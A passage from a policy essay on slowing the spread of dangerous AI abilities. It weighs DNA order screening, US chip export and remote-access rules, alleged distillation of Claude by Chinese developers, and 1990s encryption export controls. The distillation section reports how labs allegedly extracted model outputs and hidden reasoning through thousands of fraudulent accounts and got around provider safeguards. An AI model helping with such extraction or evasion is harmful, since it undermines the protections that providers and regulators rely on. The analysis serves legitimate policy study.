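Screening could improve fastest, because many of the companies that make DNA to order already do it. They compare each order with a database of known pathogens and toxins and investigate the customer if they find a match. But US companies take part voluntarily. Jason Gammack, an executive at a company that makes DNA, objects to this in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* and points out that a competitor can win business by not checking. His company would benefit from a law that bound its rivals, but his objection could still be right.

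Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. The bill would have the Commerce Department require screening of orders and customers. California is considering a similar law. Like the AI bills before this Congress, Cotton's bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by January 2027.

Screening software also has to improve, because AI can help design a sequence that does something dangerous without resembling anything in the database. The US standard was due to cover what a sequence does, as well as what it looks like, from 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that deadline, the government still had not issued guidance on how companies should comply, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026).

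The British government has committed £100 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more, mostly in free use of their models. The lab will first aim to detect new threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, according to the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that a further £65 million will go to biological surveillance and medical countermeasures. Turning these plans and budgets into working defences will take time.

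Clean air and protective equipment get less attention, but filters and masks work against airborne pathogens that nobody has identified yet. Scientists usually have to identify a pathogen before they can develop a vaccine against it.

### Years of work against months of lag

Open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly four to six months in general ability. The lag in biology may be similar. On SecureBio's tests, the altered gpt-oss matched o3 when o3 was less than four months old, though OpenAI made both models, so another developer might have needed longer. Even the first Covid-19 vaccine took eleven months to get authorized, which is longer than a lag of four to six months.

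An early warning that AI is becoming dangerous helps vaccine development less than the buffer inequality implies. Researchers can't finish a vaccine for a pathogen that doesn't exist yet, although the advance work Toner proposes would shorten the response. But governments can put air filters, masks and DNA screening in place before anyone has a dangerous model.

In a hypothetical case, installing these defences takes three years, a closed model first gives novices serious help in January 2027, and an open-weight model matches it six months later. Toner treated OpenAI's February 2025 report on Deep Research as the warning. A government that started then would finish in February 2028, seven months after the open-weight release. One that started in October 2026 would finish 27 months after the release. If developers held back such open-weight models for a year, the government that started in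 February 2025 would have its defences ready in time.

A delay of seven months might require agreement among only a handful of developers. A delay of 27 months would require many more to cooperate, because the cost of training the same model would fall about 12-fold in that time at the slow historical rate and more than 800-fold at MIRI's central rate. The ban that Hendrycks and colleagues propose on releasing models with expert virology skills is therefore most useful as a temporary measure while governments build physical defences. Even a temporary ban would need China's cooperation. Requiring developers to filter their training data might be easier to agree on, because they could still publish their models. Someone would have to check that the filtering worked, for example by repeating OpenAI's worst-case tests on the finished model.

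Advocates of managed diffusion can't count on the lag alone to give them enough time. If the next trial shows that newer models help novices much more than 2025 models did, it would be too late to start preparing most of these defences. If it shows that the models help little, cleaner air and better disease monitoring would still be useful against ordinary epidemics, whereas a long ban on open-weight models would have held back research for little benefit.

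Screening DNA orders is worth doing whether the aim is to restrict powerful AI or to prepare for its spread. Like the controls on uranium, it restricts a physical product that an attacker may need, without restricting the models. It can also stop someone using a model already on their hard drive, which rules about future releases cannot do.

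## US chip controls and the fight over distillation

Like DNA screening, US chip controls restrict a physical product. Since October 2022 the government has limited exports of the advanced chips that developers use to train AI models. Its main concern is China's government and armed forces, not terrorists. In Toner's terms, the controls have a frontier target, so they can succeed even if they only slow China down. Slowing China would also lengthen the adaptation buffer, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

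### From the first controls to the H200

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to ship the most powerful AI chips to China and restricted the equipment for making them. The rules covered civilian as well as military companies. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives the armed forces access to the best commercial technology, so controls aimed only at the military would miss much of what it uses.

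The first rules applied only to chips that both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia designed the H800, which computed as fast as its H100 but had slower connections, and sold it legally in China. DeepSeek later trained V3 on the H800. In October 2023, BIS replaced the connection speed criterion with "performance density", or computing power relative to the chip's size, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. BIS also extended the licensing requirements to 43 countries to make it harder for middlemen to pass chips on.

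The Biden administration went much further in its last week, in January 2025. Its AI diffusion rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, exempted 18 close allies from most limits and capped how many chips many other countries could receive. It would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

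President Trump then loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. In January BIS began reviewing license applications case by case, under a policy that also covers a similar AMD chip (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The conditions in the Federal Register limited shipments of each chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped to American customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warned that the sales would help China develop better frontier models.

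By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, but none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. Nvidia has since said it halted H200 shipments to China.

### Renting what China can't import

A Chinese developer can train a model on chips it doesn't own and that never enter China. It can send its code and data to a data centre in Malaysia, train the model there and download the finished weights. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power in this way was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Cloud companies widely relied on that advice, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

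The practice was publicly known. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded when the diffusion rule came out, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle and Google. He also said that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it served ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

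The House has twice passed a bill to close the gap. The first, the Remote Access Security Act, passed in 2024 but stalled in the Senate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The House passed a revised version on 12 January 2026. In May BIS confirmed that the licence requirement for chips applies to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, as Wise explains in *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered*. A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to buy restricted chips for its own data centre in Singapore, but it was less clear whether a Singaporean company needed one to buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese company.

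### Two readings of DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1, which had first appeared four months earlier. DeepSeek had built R1 on V3, whose final training run cost only about $6 million. Investors were alarmed, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Critics of the chip controls saw this as evidence that the controls were futile. They argued that a Chinese company had nearly matched the leaders despite more than two years of restrictions, and that it might even have learned to use chips more efficiently because they were scarce.

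Supporters of the controls drew the opposite lesson. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023, so V3 showed a gap in the first rules but was little evidence about the tighter ones that followed. Chips bought before a ban also keep working for years. The $6 million figure excluded earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying the hardware. And once DeepSeek had published its methods, American companies could use them on far more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money.

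A simple calculation shows why controls could take years to have much effect. Suppose a model's capability depends on the computation used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. The leaders' training computation grows fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for frontier models, while the follower's grows *g*-fold. Better algorithms multiply both by *a* each year. If the two start level, then after *t* years the follower matches what the leaders had at year *s*:

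*(5a)^s = (ga)^t*

The lag is *t − s*. For each year that passes, it grows by this fraction of a year:

*1 − log(ga) / log(5a)*

| Yearly growth in the follower's computation | Lag added each year if algorithms improve 3x | Lag added each year if algorithms improve 6x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 months | 5.7 months |
| 2x | 4.1 months | 3.2 months |
| 3x | 2.3 months | 1.8 months |
| 5x | 0 months | 0 months |

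If a developer's computing power doubles each year while the leaders' grows fivefold, the developer would fall another three or four months behind each year. An outsider could easily mistake that lag for noise in the first year, but it would be obvious after three.

The record partly favours the critics. The top row implies that Chinese developers would have lagged by one and a half to two years by early 2026 if they had got no more computation after October 2022. Epoch AI put the average lag for open-weight models at four months, only one month more than in the preceding period, though the comparison is rough because some of the best open-weight models before 2025 were American. The controls as they stood clearly did not starve Chinese AI. But Chinese developers could rent the restricted chips abroad and learn from American models, so the record can't show what controls without those gaps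 would have done.

The argument that chip controls take time to work is useful only if its supporters say when they expect to see effects and what evidence would show they were wrong. Otherwise, they could defend the controls indefinitely by saying the effects will come later.

### Copying instead of computing

Distillation lets a developer partly make up for a shortage of chips. It helps most in post-training, the stage after pretraining that teaches a model to do particular kinds of work well. The model often attempts a problem many times while a program checks the results, and the training reinforces the successful attempts. Most attempts at a hard problem fail, but they still use computing time.

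Suppose one model solves a certain type of programming problem once in 100 attempts, and a stronger model solves it half the time. The weaker model needs about 100 attempts to produce one good solution to learn from. The stronger one needs about two, and most of the computing happens on its owner's chips. A company short of chips would therefore rather collect the stronger model's answers than generate its own. It also benefits from the experts whom the stronger model's owner paid to write problems and correct mistakes. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says distillation saves most of the time and cost of developing the same abilities independently, but gives no measurement.

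Distillation does far less for pretraining. The largest campaign that Anthropic has alleged involved 151 million exchanges with Claude, or about 300 billion tokens, assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange. That is about 2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that he expects efforts against distillation to slow updates to existing models in the near term, and limits on rented computing power to slow the large pretraining runs behind new flagship models.

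A follower also can't copy an ability that the leader hasn't developed or doesn't sell. Distillation can therefore keep Chinese companies close behind American ones, but they would need their own research and computing power to take the lead.

### The accusations and the denials

Anthropic accused Chinese developers of covert distillation three times in 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) and SecurityBrief Asia's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of illicit Claude copying* (2026) give the figures for February, Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) gives the figure for June, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives those for September.

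| Accusation | Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot | Over 16 million | About 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| June | Operators linked to Alibaba | 28 million | Probably overlaps with September's count |
| September | Operators linked to Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July, over 3,500 accounts |
| September | Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
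| September | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September | Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | June and July |

DeepSeek's total is small because it covers only two weeks. It averages about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half of Alibaba's daily average over three months. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers.

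OpenAI made a narrower accusation. It said it had disrupted an attempt to extract reasoning that it hides from customers, and it linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, not from distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese developers also reject the claim that distillation explains their progress. These denials don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's counts, because a company can query Claude millions of times and still get most of its model's improvement from a better design. Measuring how much Claude's answers contributed would require training the same model with and without them, which nobody outside these companies can do.

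Anthropic holds the account records behind its figures, and it benefits if people see its Chinese rivals as copyists. US agencies have given its claims some support. On 8 September the FBI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued an alert naming six Chinese companies, including all four in the September rows, and said they had systematically mined American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). The agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the American companies. Anthropic itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit in which authors accused it of downloading pirated books for training (Fortune, 2026). This makes its complaint awkward but doesn't affect whether distillation weakens chip controls.

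American developers have responded by detecting and closing suspicious accounts and by showing customers less of how a model reasons. Some of this seems to work. Anthropic says that Z.ai first targeted the cyber abilities of its Fable model, found the defences too hard to get past and turned to the older Opus 4.6. But hiding the reasoning makes it harder for honest customers to check an answer. And a company that sells answers to millions of people can't stop distillation completely without turning away real customers who look suspicious.

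### The rule of November 2026

BIS issued a rule on rented chips on 15 November 2026, without waiting for Congress, and it took effect four days later. According to BIS (2026), the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. The new rule also formally abolished the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights.

The main provision covers exports and transfers of advanced chips to data centres in any country. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is roughly 750 H100 chips, or 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations.

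National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explain how BIS tried to prevent evasion:

- Several data centres count as one if they are connected and share work.
- The rule covers access through an intermediary, including a foreign company that trains a model for a Chinese one.
- Chips already installed abroad need authorization if their owner later starts using them for a restricted customer.
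- A supplier has to obtain information about a data centre's customers. It can't avoid responsibility by not asking.

Computing used only to recommend products or content, as on a shopping site, is exempt. Separately, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for a company with American headquarters that meets reporting requirements. The law firm Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

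A company that stays within the threshold, with 750 chips as fast as the ones DeepSeek used, could repeat V3's final training run in about five months. After two years of fivefold annual growth, a training run would be 25 times larger and would take more than ten years on the same chips. The rule therefore suits the goal of limiting frontier models, but it would do little to deny China an ability that a 2024 model already had. It also allows smaller jobs, including much of the work of adapting an existing model.

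Data centres already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. In guidance issued on 1 December, BIS gave the deadline as 17 February 2027 and said it would consider requests case by case. The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), stresses that an operator must have the licence by then and that having applied is not enough. It also says the text is unclear on whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of a data centre's restricted customers together. If it applies to each customer, a large data centre could serve many Chinese companies without a licence.

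The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate rented computing. A company challenging the rule in court could quote BIS's old advice against it. The Act would settle the matter, and could also cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States, which an export rule doesn't clearly cover.

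In early December, lawmakers were trying to add stricter measures from several chip bills to the annual defence bill, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported including some restrictions. One of the bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. That would stop an administration from approving such sales by changing a regulation, as Trump's did with the H200. By May, his officials had approved 880,000 chips, more than a thousand times the new threshold for rented chips.

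### Late models and unnamed sources

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported delays at two Chinese companies. The report, which The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed sources who said Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

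A source said the usual six months between Moonshot's major releases could become twelve or more if the company lost all its overseas computing. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so Kimi K4 would normally be due in January 2027, but the source thought it might not arrive until the middle of that year. Moonshot rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers, which makes it unusually vulnerable to the rule.

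These accounts are plausible and come from people who seem to know the companies, but nobody has confirmed them publicly. VOA's later article repeats the Reuters claims and adds analysts' opinions, so it isn't a second source for the delays. Flagship models also run late for ordinary reasons, and American restrictions are convenient for a company's staff to blame.

GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule when the rule came in, and existing data centres could keep serving Chinese customers until February. Tom's Hardware attributes the delay to reduced access to chips, but the source quoted by Reuters said that distillation safeguards had contributed to the delay so far and that chip access could cause further delay. If American action has slowed Z.ai at all, American companies' safeguards probably contributed more than the government's rule.

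There is firmer evidence that the rule has changed how chip suppliers and renters behave. Reuters cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries, and that Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg found spare computing capacity in the region. These reports suggest that Chinese companies are losing access to computing power, but such a loss takes months to show in finished models.

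Claims about a growing lag are weaker. Tom's Hardware says that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, up from the three to six months that Mozilla estimated in September, but it gives no source for the nine-month figure. The article also treats Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 as a measure of general intelligence, though Epoch was measuring cyber skills. Epoch's general estimate for early 2026 was four or six months, depending on how strictly it defined catching up. Comparing the four-month figure with a later estimate made under the stricter definition could make the lag appear to grow by two months even if it hadn't changed.

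Scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, raise a similar problem. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, well ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, with 47. But Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one for how often a model makes things up. Comparing these scores with older ones would therefore mix changes in the models with changes in the tests. Converting the 18-point gap into a lag in time would also require knowing when an American model first scored 47 on the new version.

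American companies have also been releasing better models quickly. If they speed up while Chinese companies continue at the same pace, the gap widens even though China hasn't slowed down. Defenders still benefit, since open-weight models take longer to catch up, but the wider gap doesn't by itself show that the controls worked. A better test is to compare Chinese developers' rate of progress before and after the rule, which was less than three weeks old in early December.

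A nine-month lag would still be worth having, because it would give defenders five more months than a four-month lag. In the earlier example of air filters and DNA screening, those five months would cover most of the seven-month shortfall for a government that began work in February 2025, but little of the 27-month shortfall for one that began in October 2026.

### Huawei chips, European data centres and other models to copy

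Chinese developers' most important substitute for US chips is a domestic one, Huawei's Ascend. Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to build systems around Ascend processors, and DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's programming platform to Huawei's. Huawei's hardware is far behind Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware lists the coming Ascend 950DT at 2 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second) for 4-bit calculations, against 35 to 50 for Nvidia's Rubin R200, depending on the work. By these figures, it would take about 17 to 25 Huawei chips to replace one Rubin, and more in practice, because larger groups of chips spend more time exchanging data. At 8 bits, the Ascend's listed speed is about half that of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022.

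Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Chinese chipmakers still struggle to supply enough computing power for training. He called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Huawei-based systems can reliably sustain long training runs. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own advanced chip designs made abroad, because foundries generally need a licence to ship certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved or authorized the designer.

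Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe, but this seems unlikely to replace what it loses in Asia, because the rule also applies to controlled chips in European data centres. Moonshot could rent up to the threshold, find an operator that obtains a licence, or hide that it is the customer. It could also rent from several unconnected data centres, but if it linked them to train one large model, they would count together toward the threshold.

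Moonshot has reportedly turned to distilling models from Google and Meta, whose latest releases are good enough to be worth copying, as those from Anthropic and OpenAI have become harder to exploit. One company's safeguards therefore protect the American lead only to the extent that its competitors have similar ones. Each company bears the cost of turning away its own suspicious customers, but they all share the benefit.

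Z.ai also seems to be getting better performance from smaller models. In the week of the Reuters report it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. Outside tests would have to confirm this, but one would expect such gains from a developer short of chips, and they make each further restriction less effective.

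### What late 2027 could show

According to Triolo, Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, while other Chinese developers combine Nvidia and domestic hardware. This difference offers a way to test whether the November rule is what slows Chinese AI. If it is, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall further behind in 2027 than Z.ai and DeepSeek do. If all four fall behind by similar amounts, the more likely cause is the crackdown on distillation or faster progress in the United States. The test works only if BIS refuses most of the licences that operators need after 17 February, because a rule under which licences are granted freely would add paperwork but cause little delay.

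Later models would also show whether a delay was one-time or lasting. Suppose Kimi K4 appears in mid-2027, nine months behind the best closed models. If its successor arrives within another six months and is only four months behind, Moonshot will have found substitutes and the controls will have delayed it by half a year. If the lag is still growing at the end of 2027, by roughly the three or four months a year in the table, the supporters who said that controls take time to work will have been right. Epoch AI or another evaluator would need to measure the lag with the same method throughout, preferably on private benchmarks, and include Chinese closed models as well as open ones.

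Chan's own test is how well a Chinese model performs when trained entirely on domestic chips. He expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the move to Huawei hardware could leave China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions later. If a flagship model trained that way were only a few months behind the frontier, it would mean the United States had used up most of its leverage over chips. If Huawei's systems still can't support such a training run by late 2027, then for at least another year American decisions about Nvidia's exports will still affect how fast China's models improve.

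## Encryption export controls in the 1990s

Long before it restricted AI chips, the US government restricted software. Until 2000 it limited exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Opponents of limits on AI models often cite this history as proof that such controls are futile, because foreign programmers wrote strong encryption anyway and the government eventually dropped most of the rules. The history supports their view that the controls couldn't keep strong encryption from people abroad, but it is weaker evidence that the controls didn't reduce how many people used it.

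### Forty bits for foreigners

In the early 1990s the State Department licensed most encryption exports as if they were weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised it on which exports to approve. Officials feared that encryption would help foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their messages, according to a statement quoted in the Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). No law restricted encryption inside the United States. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, software companies complained that it was impractical to make one version for Americans and another for everyone else. The export rules therefore also held back products at home.

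The department generally allowed exports of commercial encryption with 40-bit keys, and made exceptions for some banks and foreign subsidiaries of American companies. A *k*-bit key has 2^*k* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tried about 90 billion keys a second and found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The table shows how long that machine would take to try every key of a given length.

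| Key length | Time to try every key | Export rule |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 12 seconds | General limit until 1996 |
| 56 bits | 9 days | Allowed from 1996 with conditions, and from 1998 after a single review |
| 64 bits | 6.5 years | Mass-market products need no licence from January 2000, after a review |
| 128 bits | 120 billion billion years | Allowed for most customers from January 2000 |

The government wanted exported products to be weak enough for the NSA to read and strong enough to keep criminals out. Faster computers made that impossible, because the fixed limit on key length gave customers less protection each year. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with a network of about 250 workstations.

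### PGP and the Clipper chip

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave anyone with a computer strong encryption for email. Users posted it on the internet, and copies soon reached other countries. The Customs Service opened a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. A conviction might have deterred other programmers, but it could not have removed the copies of PGP already abroad.

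The export rules covered encryption code on a disk or a website but exempted the same code on paper. So in 1997 PGP's makers printed the source code of a new version in books and shipped them to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

The Clinton administration also tried to let people have strong encryption that the government could unlock. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. Investigators with legal authority could get both halves and listen in. The chip sent an extra block of data with each call so that they could identify the right key. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in 1994 that users could forge this block. The receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit checksum, so about one random forgery in 65,000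 would pass, and a computer could keep trying until one did.

Few people wanted a telephone that the US government could unlock, and the chip failed commercially. Officials then used export licences to promote the same kind of government access. From late 1996, companies could export 56-bit products if they agreed to develop a way of recovering users' keys within two years. The government dropped that condition in 1998. According to a federal advisory committee, the policy had by then hurt American sellers because foreign governments and competitors were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door.

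### Code as speech

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials replied that he needed a licence for the program, for a set of instructions in English and for an academic paper describing the method. Bernstein sued, and officials later dropped their claim over the paper.

In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 that the licensing system unconstitutionally restrained speech before publication. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy. Once they referred an application to the president, the rules set no deadline for a decision, and no court could review the result.

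That September, the court withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, and then the government changed the rules. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, and the case continued into 2003, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

Other courts disagreed about the same question. A federal judge ruled against Philip Karn, upholding export controls on a disk of source code even though the State Department had let him export a book containing the same code. In April 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left open whether national security could justify restricting it. These cases put pressure on the government but did not establish that export controls on software were unconstitutional.

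The encryption rulings might do little to protect a company that wanted to publish a dangerous AI model. The Bernstein judges stressed that programmers write source code for people to read, and that a computer can't run it until another program translates it. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, so a court could more easily treat them as part of a machine.

### Counting 805 foreign products

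Companies opposed to the controls argued that customers abroad would buy from someone else. The best evidence comes from *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey by researchers at George Washington University and the security company Network Associates. They started with a database that Trusted Information Systems, another security company, had maintained from 1993 to 1997. They updated it in three weeks by searching the web, reading trade magazines and buyers' guides, and asking on cryptography mailing lists.

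| | December 1997 | May 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign encryption products | 656 | 805 |
| Countries producing them | 29 | 35 |
| Foreign makers and distributors | 474 | 512 |

Britain had the most products, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 of the 805 products used one of five strong encryption methods, such as Triple DES, which applies the older 56-bit DES method three times. Many of the others still offered ordinary DES.

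The survey is good evidence that foreign companies could make strong encryption and that customers had alternatives to American products, but weaker evidence that American controls caused the growth. Online shopping and banking were expanding quickly, so demand for encryption would have risen under any rules. Hoffman and colleagues didn't update their list of American products, though they thought the number had probably grown too. Some of the increase may also have come from better searching. Mexico's total, for example, rose from one to six because the researchers found a company they had missed.

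A list of products also doesn't show how many people bought each one. An earlier 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had found that American software still dominated world markets, but that the controls might have discouraged companies from improving their security features. The two findings are compatible, because hundreds of foreign products could exist while most people kept using American ones.

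The survey's claim that foreign products were about as good as American ones is based on products that Network Associates' laboratory had bought or downloaded over the years, and the report gives no test results. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that opposed the controls, paid for part of the research. In *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, a paper from the libertarian Cato Institute, Wolfe (1998) went further and predicted that foreign researchers would have more opportunities as American patents expired.

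Individual companies' decisions are clearer evidence that the rules moved some work abroad. RSA Security, a leading American encryption company, hired foreign developers to write its software because strong encryption was easier to import than to export, according to *Attack of the week* (2015), by the cryptographer Matthew Green. Hoffman and colleagues reported that PGP's company and Sun also acquired foreign expertise and kept it abroad, where export rules were looser.

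The controls gave foreign companies a selling point. Cybernetica, in Estonia, promised customers that there were no "political" restrictions on the length of its keys. Brokat, a German start-up, sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and the federal advisory committee said Brokat had won half of the European market for internet banking software. The controls had helped Brokat enter a business much larger than encryption, which made up no more than a tenth of its revenue.

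### Retreat, one exception at a time

In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government, concluded that widespread use of encryption was inevitable and would do more good than harm. It still favoured loosening the controls gradually, an approach close to managed diffusion. According to Tech Monitor, the committee advised the government to make 56-bit products easy to export and to raise the threshold periodically as technology improved.

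The US government relaxed its encryption export controls over about four years. In December 1996 it moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, now called BIS, under the rule *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). It loosened the rules for banks in 1997 and for insurers, hospitals and online merchants in 1998.

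*Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration, made the largest change when it took effect that January. It let companies sell products with keys of any length to people and businesses in most countries, usually after a technical review. Programmers could publish open-source code without a review if they sent the bureau a copy or the web address. That October the bureau further eased sales to the European Union and eight other countries, and stopped treating their governments differently from other customers.

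The United States stopped trying to keep strong encryption from the public but still controlled the sales it could see. The January rule kept restrictions on exports to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, and it still required a licence to sell specialized products to many foreign governments.

### What the intelligence agencies gained

The NSA has not published a record of what it could read because of the controls, so nobody outside the government can measure the benefit, though there probably was some. Opponents thought the controls had a significant effect. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* called them "the most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption".

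From the mid-1990s, when secure web browsing began, until January 2000, export controls kept the default encryption in browsers weak for much of the world. Foreign advertisements also support this conclusion. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a product called WebSecure that added strong encryption to browsers limited to 40-bit keys. It would have had few customers if most people abroad had already replaced their weak browsers. Green notes that foreigners could easily get past the checks on who could download the strong versions, but many people use whatever comes with their computer.

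Weak default encryption is valuable to an agency that collects large amounts of traffic. It is much less useful against a particular terrorist, who could have used PGP since 1991. The agencies also kept some access after the controls ended. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) found that leaked NSA documents were consistent with the agency having broken a widely used method with keys twice as long as the old export limit allowed.

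### The weak mode that stayed

Websites in the 1990s had to serve both American browsers and exported ones with weaker encryption, so engineers designed secure connections to use the strongest method that the browser and the site both supported. After the government relaxed the export rules, many site operators left the weak "export-grade" mode switched on.

In 2015 researchers from the French institute INRIA, Microsoft Research and the Spanish institute IMDEA showed how to use export-grade encryption in an attack on modern browsers, called FREAK. Someone able to intercept a connection could change the browser's request to ask for export-grade encryption. The site would reply with a weak 512-bit key for RSA, a method whose security depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Because of a software error, some browsers accepted this key even though they hadn't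 asked for it. The attacker could then factor the number and read or alter everything sent over the connection.

Finding the prime factors of an export-grade RSA key took about seven and a half hours and $104 of rented computing. Many servers kept reusing their weak key until someone restarted them, so one calculation could expose many connections. According to *Attack of the week*, as many as 36.7% of 14 million sites supported export-grade RSA, including the NSA's own.

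A second attack, Logjam, exploited a flaw in the design of the negotiation. It worked against a different method of agreeing on keys, which relies on a large prime number that many sites share. Adrian and colleagues spent a week on calculations for each of the two most common export-grade primes and could then break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Of the million most popular websites, 8.4% of those with secure connections were vulnerable.

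Researchers demonstrated both attacks, and neither paper reports that criminals had used them. Careless programming and old settings contributed to the vulnerabilities, as did the export rules. But without those rules, engineers would have had no reason to build a deliberately weak mode, which still exposed Americans and foreigners to attack 15 years after the government stopped requiring it.

### Satellites without American parts

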